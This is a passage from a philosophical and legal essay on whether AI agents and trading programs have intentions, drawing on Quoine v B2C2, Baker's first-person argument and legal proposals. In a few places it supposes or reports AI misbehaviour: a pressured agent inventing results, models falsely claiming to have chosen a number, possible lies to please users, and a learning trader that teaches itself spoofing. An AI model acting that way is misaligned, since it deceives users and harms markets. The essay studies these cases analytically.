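An agent finishing a task is weaker evidence about where its persistence comes from. The model's input includes the user's request and the task list at each step, so the agent may keep to its goal only because it rereads them. In the Hangman experiment, Qwen3 32B did far better when the surrounding program made it rewrite its notes than when that decision was left to the model, so much of the persistence came from the engineers' design.

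An agent that relies on notes may still have intentions, since people rely on notes too. A woman who writes "pay the plumber" in her diary for Friday may not think of it again until then, but all week she still intends to pay him. If someone changes the entry to "pay the plumber twice", she will probably be puzzled, because she remembers what she decided and why. Researchers could test an agent the same way by altering one item on its list halfway through a job. If the agent noticed that the item conflicted with its earlier work and restored it, that would show it was using more than the list.

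Finishing a long task does not show that an agent reconsiders when it should. Cohen and Levesque's fanatical agent would finish even if the user no longer wanted the result. To learn whether an agent responds to reasons, researchers need tasks in which the agent should stop.

### Representing the world and being disposed to act

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They divide this into two questions, whether models represent the world and whether models have stable dispositions to act, and reach different conclusions about the two.

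Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models have internal representations of the world. Their main example is a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A separate program could classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. They argue that language models meet the conditions of all the main theories of representation they survey. Depending on the theory, an inner state must carry information about the world, affect behaviour, support sensible reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, or owe its existence to a process of selection.

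They regard the question about action as open. Their best evidence in favour is coding agents, but they give three reasons for caution: an agent's goals come from its user's instructions, it starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, and its behaviour may come from a patchwork of training and prompts rather than a coherent set of desires.

The first reason is weak. A colleague whom Paul asks to check the figures can intend to check them, and the card players in the experiment with early cards got their plans from psychologists. Unless the program stores its intentions, the lack of memory rules out those that last from one session to the next, but it doesn't rule out shorter ones. The third reason is stronger, because it affects how well anyone can use a goal they attribute to the agent to predict what it will do.

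Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, since a small change in the wording of a prompt can produce very different behaviour. They suggest two replies. Each session might be a separate agent, so an agent playing chess in one session would have no interest in a poem written in another. Or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the variation, in which case some of the inconsistent answers are lies.

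The game results weaken both replies. Treating each session as an agent explains differences between sessions, but not why GPT-4o's pick changed within a single game. And if the models had chosen a word and were lying about it, keeping their private reasoning should not have helped them much. It raised their Hangman scores from between 2 and 12 percent to between 82 and 98 percent, which suggests that without it they had not chosen a word. Neither result counts against an agent that has written down its plan.

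### Whether a model can promise

When a language model writes "I will check the figures tomorrow", it looks like a promise, but many philosophers doubt that a model can make one. Most of the debate is about assertion, or putting something forward as true. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) sets out a common argument: assertion is intentional speech, and people speak intentionally because of a prior intention. On this argument, language models do not make assertions if they have no full-blooded intentions.

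Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, attributes an argument of this kind to Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn. But when Butlin and Viebahn (2025) summarize their case in *AI assertion*, they rely on two other requirements. A speaker must produce outputs whose function is to describe things, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. They think a model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. Later training for accuracy may enable a model to meet it, but the model still fails the second.

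Neither version shows whether models have intentions. The argument from missing intentions has as a premise that models have none, so it can't support that claim. The argument from sanctions doesn't depend on that premise, but it supports only the conclusion that models don't assert things. Intending to do something doesn't require anyone who could impose sanctions, since a castaway alone on an island can intend to fish tomorrow although nobody is there to hold her to it.

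A defender of chatbots could also question whether they really can't be sanctioned, since a user can complain and the model may apologise and change its answer. But the complaint usually doesn't carry over to the next session, so it has little of the effect a reproach has on a person who has let someone down.

*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* gives a different reply on behalf of models. Even if their output is only "quasi-assertion", a reader may learn from it as she would from an assertion, because the intention behind a statement may make no difference to how she gets knowledge from it. This reply works less well for promises. Paul wants more than the information that someone will check the figures, because he is relying on whoever made the promise to keep it even when something more interesting comes up. If a timer and a calendar entry reliably bring the check about, he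 can rely on them without a promise, as he relies on an alarm clock.

Tiehen's own argument leaves open whether models can form intentions. On the view he adopts, to assert something, a speaker must intend to produce a belief in a listener by getting the listener to recognise that intention. This takes a *theory of mind*, an understanding of how beliefs and desires cause behaviour. Tiehen thinks that language models cannot have one, because the statistical patterns they learn from do not determine what causes what. For instance, in old church records from Murcia in Spain, rain was more likely after people prayed for it, but only because droughts led people to pray and tended to end in rain.

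If Tiehen is right, a model might intend to check the figures but be unable to promise Paul that it will. Tiehen acknowledges that his premise about causes is controversial, and he has to explain by some other mechanism why models do fairly well on standard tests of theory of mind. A coding agent also gets a kind of evidence that the records from Murcia lack, because it changes a program and sees what happens.

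Others take a position in between. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, treat chatbots as "proto-assertors", which do something short of full assertion. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, compares talking with a chatbot to a game of make-believe, where the chatbot's words have meaning only within the fiction. On this view, "I will check the figures" would be like an actor's line "I will kill the king tonight". But an actor playing a murderer has intentions of his own, such as getting the line right. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, similarly objects that comparisons with role-play usually presuppose an agent who plays the role.

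It is also unclear who has let Paul down if nobody checks the figures. Butlin and Viebahn discuss the possibility that a model speaks for people, as a spokesman does. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr (2025) argues that treating chatbots as such proxies leaves nobody responsible for some of what they produce, and that the chatbot itself seems the best candidate for that responsibility. He then faces a dilemma, because either chatbots do not really speak or people need a broader notion of responsibility.

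### Sampling and choosing

Keshet would take the first option, because he thinks nothing in a language model takes on a commitment. He argues that a person who intends to keep a promise understands the future act as something she is committed to. She can later recognise whether she kept the promise, and can own up to what she did or disown it. A language model may give different answers on two runs because its tokens are sampled partly at random, but Keshet says this randomness does not make the model the author of either answer.

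He is right that sampling is not choosing, but that does not rule out a model making choices. Users can switch sampling off, and if a model chooses anything, it does so in the computation that makes one answer far more probable than another. Similarly, a person who flips a coin to pick between two restaurants has already chosen to eat out.

Keshet answers that training rewards a model for capturing statistical patterns in text, so its competence comes from recognising patterns rather than grasping meaning. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call a very similar inference the "redescription fallacy": concluding that a model only predicts tokens because its first training rewarded it for predicting them. This ignores later training for other purposes, and it mistakes what shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does. For example, a model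 could learn to represent an Othello board because doing so helps it predict moves. Shevlin likewise thinks that mechanistic explanations are often used too quickly to dismiss explanations in terms of beliefs and desires, since both can be true at different levels.

This reply weakens Keshet's argument from training, but not his point about ownership. The number games support that point, because saying "I have thought of a number" should commit a speaker to one number, and it did not commit most of the models to one. An agent that keeps notes is a harder case for Keshet. It can compare its task list with what it has done, find that it sent the report before checking the figures, and write to Paul to withdraw it. Keshet would presumably answer that the comparison means nothing to the agent. But he can say that of any behaviour, so the dispute returns to whether anything can mean something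 to a machine.

His conclusion is also about moral responsibility, which requires more than intention. A toddler who climbs on a chair to reach the biscuits intends to get them, though nobody would hold her morally responsible for it.

### States that resemble emotions

An agent that keeps its plans and corrects its mistakes might still not satisfy premise 2, which requires the act or its failure to matter to whoever intends it. Researchers can look inside a model for states that resemble emotions and test them as they tested "rabbit".

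Suppose researchers find a pattern that is active when a model reads or writes about desperation, and that when they strengthen it in an agent running out of time to check Paul's figures, the agent becomes more likely to invent the results. The pattern would then have one of the effects that desperation has in people. In Frank's example, anger made the owner of the briefcase go to court at a loss, and a state in a model could similarly keep it on a course of action or make it abandon one. Monitoring the pattern would help an engineer predict the agent's behaviour.

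This would not show that the agent was desperate. The pattern might represent a character's desperation, as a novelist can represent a murderer's rage while feeling calm. Showing that the pattern changes the model's behaviour would not settle the question either, because a representation of someone else's desperation could also affect what the model writes next.

Shevlin distinguishes between "shallow" and "deep" psychological concepts. Belief and desire are shallow, because whether a system has them depends relatively little on how it is built. Whether a deep concept applies depends more on what goes on inside the system. If feeling desperate is a deep concept, a model could behave exactly as a desperate person would and still not feel desperate.

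Premise 2 also has a weaker reading, which requires only that the agent have something at stake. It is hard to say what the agent's stake would be. If it doesn't check the figures, Paul's report will be wrong and he may lose a client, but the session ends the same way for the agent whether it succeeds or fails. Its training adjusted it to produce answers that people rated highly, but that does not make a low rating bad for it. Finding a state that works like caring therefore doesn't answer Haugeland's complaint that computers don't give a damn, unless caring is nothing more than having a state with those effects.

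### Who contradicts whom

Most of the experiments with hidden numbers and words do not show models contradicting themselves in the way premise 3 describes, although they seem to.

In Hangman, the model reveals one word in one branch of the conversation and confirms a different word in another, but no branch has any record of the others. The same is true of the copies that Luo and colleagues questioned, and of the separate conversations in which Huang and colleagues asked about different numbers. If someone could copy a woman who had thought of the number 7, each copy would answer 7. Different answers from copies of a model are therefore good evidence that it had not settled on anything, but not that any copy went back on a decision. The model's error was writing "I have thought of a number" when it had not.

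Keshet gives a similar example, in which a model defends promise-keeping in one conversation and excuses promise-breaking in the next. If each session is a separate agent, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest, the two agents disagree as two people might. If all the sessions belong to one agent, that agent cannot remember what it said in other sessions, so it has no chance to notice the conflict.

Contradictions within a single conversation are closer to the human case. GPT-4o gave incompatible answers about its object even though it had access to all its earlier answers. People also contradict themselves when they lose track of a long story. But GPT-4o's contradictions are not evidence that it acted against an intention, since it may never have had an object in mind.

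A model that promised to check some figures and did not may write "I'm sorry, I forgot", which raises the question of who is speaking. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that chatbots cannot apologise, because they have no beliefs about themselves as themselves and only echo other people's first-person language. "I forgot" is false of a chat program that stopped running after its last reply, because it had no chance to remember. Still, Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" suggests that some models do more than echo, since they draw on an earlier internal state of their own when they judge whether they meant a word.

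The best candidate for self-contradiction is an agent with stored notes. Suppose its list reads "do not send the report until the figures are checked", and the agent reads the list but sends the report without checking the figures. The item is still on the list and still controls the agent's later behaviour, so it conflicts with what the agent has just done, as Paul's intention to leave conflicts with his accepting a drink. An engineer might call this a malfunction, since he built the agent to follow its list. But if the agent notices the conflict and treats sending the report as its own mistake, it is applying a standard that it wrote for itself at the start of the job. That is closer to Paul at the party than anything a bare model does in the number games, although premise 2 would still distinguish the agent from Paul if the unchecked figures matter to him but not to the agent.

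## Whose intention a trading program carries out

In April 2017, a trading program sold cryptocurrency on a Singapore exchange for about 250 times its market price while nobody was watching. The program had followed a conditional rule as fixed as the lock's. The judges who heard the resulting case agreed that the program had no mind, but they disagreed about whose state of mind should count instead.

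### A fallback price of ten bitcoin

A company called Quoine owned the exchange. B2C2, an English company, traded on it using software that placed orders with very little human involvement. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had written almost all of the software. According to the Singapore International Commercial Court (2019), which tried the case, the software set its prices by taking the 20 best orders on each side of the exchange's order book, ignoring very small ones, and calculating a price from the rest.

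The software would have had nothing to calculate from if the order book were empty, and would have stopped. Boonen wanted it to run without supervision, so he had it always add invented "deep prices" to its own copy of the book. His first deep price for selling ether, a cryptocurrency, was close to infinity, and a later one was about 50 bitcoin. In June 2016 he lowered it to 10 bitcoin. He wanted a price that exchanges would not reject, but so favourable that B2C2 "would not regret it" if somebody accepted.

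The order book emptied because of an oversight at Quoine. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but did not update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. By one estimate, that program was responsible for 98 percent of the trades that kept the market supplied with offers. It stopped placing new orders for ether, and nobody at Quoine noticed because someone had disabled the alert for such failures.

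Late on 19 April, Quoine's system calculated that a trader called Pulsar, which had borrowed ether, no longer had enough collateral. It began buying ether on Pulsar's behalf at the best price available. The first purchases cost about 0.04 bitcoin per ether. The price climbed to 1 bitcoin as the cheaper offers ran out, and at 11:52 pm the system accepted B2C2's offers at 9.99999 and 10 bitcoin. It also bought ether from B2C2 for a second trader, Yu Tomita. Pulsar had only about 13.5 bitcoin, but the system charged it more than 3,000 because nobody had programmed the system to check Pulsar's balance.

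*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal, concerned 13 trades in which B2C2 sold 309.25 ether for 3,092.5 bitcoin. At the market rate, the ether was worth about 12.4 bitcoin. Using the values in B2C2's own software, the company had sold about $15,000 of ether for $3.7 million.

At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took back the bitcoin. B2C2 sued, relying on the exchange's terms, which made completed orders irreversible, and won at trial in March 2019. In February 2020, four of the five appeal judges agreed that Quoine had broken its contract, but the court overturned a separate finding that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for B2C2.

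### Whose state of mind counted, and when

Quoine's main defence was that the buyers had made a mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other party knows it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party should have known of the mistake and acted unconscionably. Judges normally apply these rules by asking what people knew when they made the contract, but nobody at B2C2 knew at the time that there was a contract.

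The trial judge compared the software to a kitchen blender. Programs like B2C2's, he wrote, "have no mind of their own" and "do not know why they are doing something". To find out why a blender is running, a court would ask what the cook who switched it on had in mind. But the person who switches on trading software may not know how it will respond, so the judge asked what Boonen, who had decided how it would respond, knew and intended when he wrote the relevant part of the code.

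The appeal court extended the period up to the moment of the contract. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* describes this as a partial departure from the trial court's approach. The extension makes sense because a person's intentions can change while the code stays the same. If Boonen had learned on 15 April that Quoine's price feed was broken and had left his software running to profit, he would have intended to exploit the failure, although he had no such intention when he wrote the code.

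The appeal judges asked whether Boonen had known that only a mistaken buyer would accept the deep price, and whether he had set it to take advantage of such a mistake. They accepted the trial judge's finding that he had not. Boonen had realised that the software might offer ether at 10 bitcoin, but he thought a sale unlikely and had not considered in detail how one might happen. He mainly wanted to keep the software running and to protect B2C2, though he admitted he would have hoped for a profit. The trial judge called this opportunistic but not sinister.

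The majority also doubted that the buyers had made the right kind of mistake. Pulsar had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which was a mistake about the circumstances of the contract, not its terms.

Under this test, a court could treat another programmer quite differently if he wrote exactly the same code because he expected exchanges to break down and wanted to profit from their customers' mistakes. His program would make the same sales at the same prices. Because the code is identical, the difference in intention has to lie in the programmers, as it would if a program's intention were derived from its programmer's.

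### Why it mattered that the program was deterministic

Both courts stressed that the software was *deterministic*, meaning that it always produces the same output from the same input. The appeal judges reasoned that such a program can only do what its programmer programmed it to do, so a court that traces the output back to its source will arrive at the programmer. They also said B2C2's software could not develop its own responses to new conditions.

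The inability to develop new responses supports their reasoning better than determinism does. A language model that always takes the most probable word is deterministic too, but nobody chose "rabbit" for the end of its couplet. If Boonen's program had picked at random between deep prices of 9 and 10 bitcoin, it would not have been deterministic, but a court would still have had good reason to ask him about both numbers, because he would have chosen them.

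B2C2's software calculated even its ordinary prices from other people's orders, so Boonen did not choose those prices and could not have known them in advance. But he had chosen the method of calculation, much as someone who writes a spreadsheet chooses how it will add up figures they have not yet seen.

The trial judge left open how the law should treat artificial intelligence that "could be said to have a mind of its own". He quoted a remark by Lord Briggs from a 2018 UK Supreme Court patent case. Some patents cover making a product only when it is made for a particular purpose, and Lord Briggs thought a court would have to identify a purpose even if robots did all the work in the factory. Judges already identify the governing mind of a company, he wrote, and would no doubt manage to do the same for robots.

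### What a reasonable trader would have seen

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting appeal judge, thought the majority had focused on the wrong time. Their test required Boonen to have foreseen these particular trades or to have believed in advance that every possible sale at the deep price would result from a mistake. Mance would instead ask what a reasonable trader would have thought if he had known what was happening that night. He had no doubt that such a trader would have recognised a fundamental error, because Boonen had recognised one as soon as he saw the trades.

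Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords". In his view, people who trade by computer do not agree to accept whatever results from an obvious breakdown. He would also want a court to be able to cancel trades that resulted from, for example, a mouse eating through the cable connecting the exchange to its source of prices, provided that nobody else had come to rely on them. He thought it unconscionable for B2C2 to keep the money once it knew what had happened, even though it had done nothing wrong beforehand.

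The majority found this approach artificial, since the traders had chosen to let computers make their contracts and had not bargained for a chance to review them. That is a reasonable point about how to allocate risk, but Mance's test takes better account of what the program lacked. A person at B2C2's desk would have noticed that the price made no sense and wondered why. The program could not treat an absurd price as a sign that something was wrong, because its rule covered only an empty order book. Under Mance's test, the court makes up for the judgment missing at midnight by considering afterwards how a reasonable trader would have responded to the price.

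The judges assumed that this program had no intention, and none of them needed to ask whether any program could have one. The case therefore illustrates premise 4 of the argument against machine intentions but gives no new support for its strong version.

### Conditional intent in criminal law

Boonen thought the deep price would probably never matter. Could he still have intended to sell at that price if the order book emptied? Criminal courts have had to answer a similar question about people who plan to cause harm only if a certain condition is met.

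In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the US Supreme Court considered a federal law against taking a car by force or intimidation "with the intent to cause death or serious bodily harm". François Holloway and an accomplice had threatened drivers with a gun and demanded their keys. The accomplice testified that they did not plan to hurt anyone, but that he would have used the gun if a driver had given him a hard time. Holloway argued that this was not an intent to kill or injure, because it depended on a condition that the robbers hoped to avoid.

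The court ruled against him by seven votes to two. It held that an intent to harm the driver if necessary was enough, even if the driver gave up the car and the condition was never met. The majority said that a robber who is bluffing does not have the required intent, though he may intimidate the driver just as effectively. The same distinction applies to Kavka's defender, who may be bluffing or may conditionally intend to retaliate.

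Justice Scalia dissented because he thought ordinary English did not support the majority. He wrote that a man with a seriously ill friend would not say he intended to go to the friend's funeral next week without adding "if he dies". Scalia accepted that people have conditional intentions, but he denied that the word "intent" alone covers a plan that depends on an unlikely event the person hopes will not happen. His objection is about how to read a statute, so it does not support the idea that a conditional state cannot be an intention.

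Under the Model Penal Code, an influential draft for American criminal statutes, a conditional purpose is generally enough to establish intent, unless the condition removes the harm the law is meant to prevent. For example, someone who enters a house intending to take a painting only if it turns out to be her own does not intend to steal.

By this standard, Boonen could have had a conditional intention to sell ether at 10 bitcoin, since he had decided in advance what his company would offer if the order book emptied. But he did not intend to sell at that price to someone who was making a mistake. The judges looked for an intention in Boonen and not in his software because they thought the software had nothing like a mind, and the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker has argued that no machine could. The "if" in the program does not explain the judges' choice, since Boonen's own intention could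 also have been conditional.

### Baker's argument from the first person

Baker's 1981 argument, as Berkich reconstructs it, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To be an agent, something must be able to form intentions.
2. To form intentions, it must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. No machine can have such a perspective.
4. Therefore no machine can be an agent.

Premise 2 of her argument depends on the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda's account of intention. On this account, a person who intends to do A is disposed to think, and to endorse, a thought of the form "I shall do A". Baker argues that no name or description can replace the "I". For example, Oedipus, not realising that he killed Laius, demands that people find the killer. His thought is about himself, but he would not express it using "I". For Baker, thinking of oneself in the first person also means being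 conscious of one's thoughts as one's own.

The exchange's records identify B2C2 as trader 5776. A program could store the sentence "trader 5776 will sell ether at 10 bitcoin" and act on it. On Baker's view, this would not amount to having the thought "I shall sell", even if the program also stored the information that it was acting for trader 5776.

Baker supports her third premise by arguing that computers can only apply rules to the information they receive. All of this information is in the third person, and no amount of it forces anyone to conclude "that is me". She infers that computers cannot lie, make promises or be malevolent, because all three require intentions.

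### Berkich's reply and the Mars rovers

Berkich objects first that Baker's account of intention is too demanding even for people. He imagines a caveman called Thog who sees a sabre-toothed tiger. If Thog had to think "I shall climb this tree" and endorse the thought before he climbed, the delay might get him killed. Davidson's account doesn't require him to form and endorse such a thought first.

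The example is less damaging than Berkich suggests. Castañeda's account requires only a disposition to have the thought, so Thog might satisfy it without thinking the words as he runs. But Baker would still have to explain why anyone who intends something must have even the disposition. The toddler who climbs up for the biscuits intends to get them, but she probably cannot yet think of her thoughts as her own.

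Berkich's other objection is that Baker's picture of programming is too narrow. He compares it to a wind-up toy car that follows a route set by whoever cut the notches in its plastic disk. Many machines instead gather information through sensors, learn by trial and error, or write further programs. Alan Turing made a similar point in 1950 when he considered how a machine could learn if its rules never changed. He compared it to a country whose constitution is fixed but whose lesser rules can change.

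Berkich's main example is the pair of Mars rovers, Spirit and Opportunity. Mission control told them where to go, but the rovers mapped the ground, compared possible routes by slope and obstacles, and followed the one they selected. Nobody on Earth had programmed those routes. Berkich thinks this comes closer to Davidson's model of intention, though he calls it intention "of the crudest sort" and admits that someone would still have to show that a computer can have beliefs and attitudes.

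The rovers refute the toy-car picture of programming but not Baker's claim about the first person, because a camera on Mars only gives a computer more third-person information. Berkich grants that nobody knows how to program the perspective Baker describes, and his case depends on showing that intentions can exist without it.

The rovers are better candidates for having intentions than B2C2's software because they compared several routes to a destination and chose one based on how well it would get them there. If a rock blocked that route, a rover could look for another, whereas B2C2's software could not look for another way to achieve the deep price's purpose. Nobody wrote the rovers' routes into their programs, but that alone does not distinguish them, since nobody wrote in B2C2's ordinary prices either.

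### A dog's point of view

Baker later distinguished two kinds of first-person perspective. A *robust* perspective, which only persons have, includes a concept of oneself as oneself. A *rudimentary* perspective requires no such concept, and Baker attributes it to infants and many animals. Baker's example is a dog that remembers where it buried a bone. The dog has no concept of itself but still reasons from its own place in the world. It reasons, roughly, that it wants the bone, the bone is over there, and so it should dig over there.

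On this later view, the dog is a minimal agent. It cannot reflect on its reasons as a rational agent can, or be responsible for what it does as a moral agent can. If minimal agents can form intentions, then an intention does not require an irreducible first-person perspective, and the second premise of her 1981 argument is too strong.

Berkich thinks this might leave room for minimal agency in machines, although Baker could still reply that no amount of programming produces even a rudimentary perspective. He also points out that Baker does not explain how a child with a rudimentary perspective grows into a person with a robust one. Children normally do this as they develop, so it is hard to say in advance what a machine would need in order to do the same.

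A rover's map resembles the dog's point of view in that it shows where rocks and slopes are in relation to the rover. It is harder to find anything in the rover that corresponds to wanting the bone. The dog will be hungry or disappointed if the bone is gone, but a rover, like the delivery robot, is no worse off if it fails. Baker's later distinction therefore makes it easier for a machine to meet the first-person requirement, but not the requirement that something matter to the agent.

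### Whether a designer's purpose gets in the way

Someone might accept all this and still say that the rovers only carried out their engineers' intentions. NASA built them to explore Mars, so whatever purpose they had came from NASA.

The card players also got their plans from outside, so the outside origin of a plan does not settle the matter. Shepherds breed and train a sheepdog to herd sheep, but the dog may still intend to get a stray ewe through the gate. Baker herself argued in 2008 that artefacts are not inferior to natural objects just because people make them for a purpose. She noted that new kinds of thing, such as viruses engineered to kill cancer cells, blur the line between artefacts and natural objects.

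The sales at 10 bitcoin surprised Boonen because he had not thought through what his rule would do. His surprise does not mean that his software had an intention of its own.

A better test is how the machine behaves in a situation its designer did not foresee. When the order book emptied because of a forgotten password, B2C2's software could use only Boonen's number. When a rover came to a rock nobody knew about, it could use its map and its destination to work out what to do. The engineers intended it to reach the destination, but that intention did not specify whether to go left or right. If the rover had any intention of its own, it was only something like going round the rock to the left.

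Even then, the rover evaluated routes by its engineers' standards and, like the Tileworld agents, could not reconsider its overall goal, whereas a sheepdog can lose interest in the sheep. The case for derived intention is therefore strong for the rover's overall goal but weaker for the steps it selected, and a single rover may have both derived intentions and intentions of its own.

### Three proposals for programs that learn

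An intention is harder to trace back to a programmer when the program learns its own methods. Suppose a company trains a program to make money on an exchange and does not tell it how. By trial and error, the program learns to place large orders to buy, wait for other traders to raise their prices, sell to them, and cancel the large orders before anyone fills them. American law on futures trading prohibits this practice, called *spoofing*, and defines it as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it is carried out. If nobody at the company wanted or foresaw this, a court that asked only about the programmer's intention would find no intent to spoof.

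Hal Ashton, in *Definitions of Intent Suitable for Algorithms*, proposes looking for the intention in the program. Roughly, an algorithm directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can recognise the result, aims at it, and expects that its action may cause it. He also defines intent for results that are a means to something else and for side effects that are almost certain. A further definition covers *ulterior intent*, in which an agent does one thing to do or bring about another later. Ashton bases these definitions on existing legal concepts and treats whether an algorithm can deserve blame as a separate question.

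Spoofing requires ulterior intent, because the trader must intend to cancel an order when she places it. A program that planned the whole sequence in advance could meet Ashton's definition. It is less clear whether the definition would cover a program that placed each order and only later calculated that cancelling was best. Other traders would see the same orders, but this program, like the one in the toxin puzzle that stores no plans, would not have settled on cancelling beforehand. Investigators applying the definition might have to examine how a program works as well as what it did.

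Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin take the opposite approach in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that because AI programs lack intentions, laws that depend on intention could let the people who use these programs escape liability. In their view, courts should instead apply objective standards to the people and companies responsible. A court might presume that a company intended the foreseeable results of its actions, or ask whether it took reasonable care. In the spoofing case, the court could ask whether the company had tested for this well-known form of manipulation and monitored how often its program cancelled orders.

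Ayres and Balkin's proposal is practical because nobody has to search a neural network for an intention. It also resembles Mance's appeal to a reasonable trader. But a standard of reasonable care treats a company that overlooked the danger much like one that hoped its program would learn to spoof, so criminal law would still need a way to tell them apart. And since Ayres and Balkin assume that AI programs have no intentions, their proposal cannot be evidence for that assumption.

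In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay think this kind of denial overestimates how much legal intent depends on inner states. They cite an American case from 1954 in which a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably seemed serious. Companies can also be guilty of crimes that require intent, although a company has no mind apart from the people in it.

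In their view, legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility. They would have courts weigh several factors to decide whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and then attribute that conduct to the people or companies behind it. The system would not become a legal person. For contracts, American statutes already do part of this by recognising agreements that "electronic agents" make without human review. Gervais and Nay say that the decision to use such a system supplies the necessary intent, which is consistent with the majority's reasoning in Singapore.

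The law could therefore treat the learning trader differently for different purposes. Its orders could bind the company as intended offers, even if a criminal court declined to treat the spoofing as the company's deliberate crime. Gervais and Nay also ran experiments on whether AI agents keep pursuing a goal through repeated failures and develop negotiating strategies that nobody programmed. They use the results to show how far an agent's conduct can depart from its initial instructions, not to show that it has a mind.

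In practice, their proposal may be closer to Ayres and Balkin's than their criticism suggests, since both allow courts to ascribe intentions and keep responsibility with people. Recent lawsuits also focus increasingly on what companies did. Gervais and Nay discuss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a death allegedly linked to a chatbot, as part of a trend in which courts examine how a product was designed and how people could be expected to use it. A court can decide such a case without finding that the chatbot intended anything.

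Of these proposals, only Ashton's makes the answer depend on whether the program has states that work like intentions. A court that followed Gervais and Nay could treat spoofing as intentional because doing so allocated responsibility fairly, just as it could hold the farmer to a sale he never meant to make. Neither decision would show whether the program or the farmer actually had the intention.
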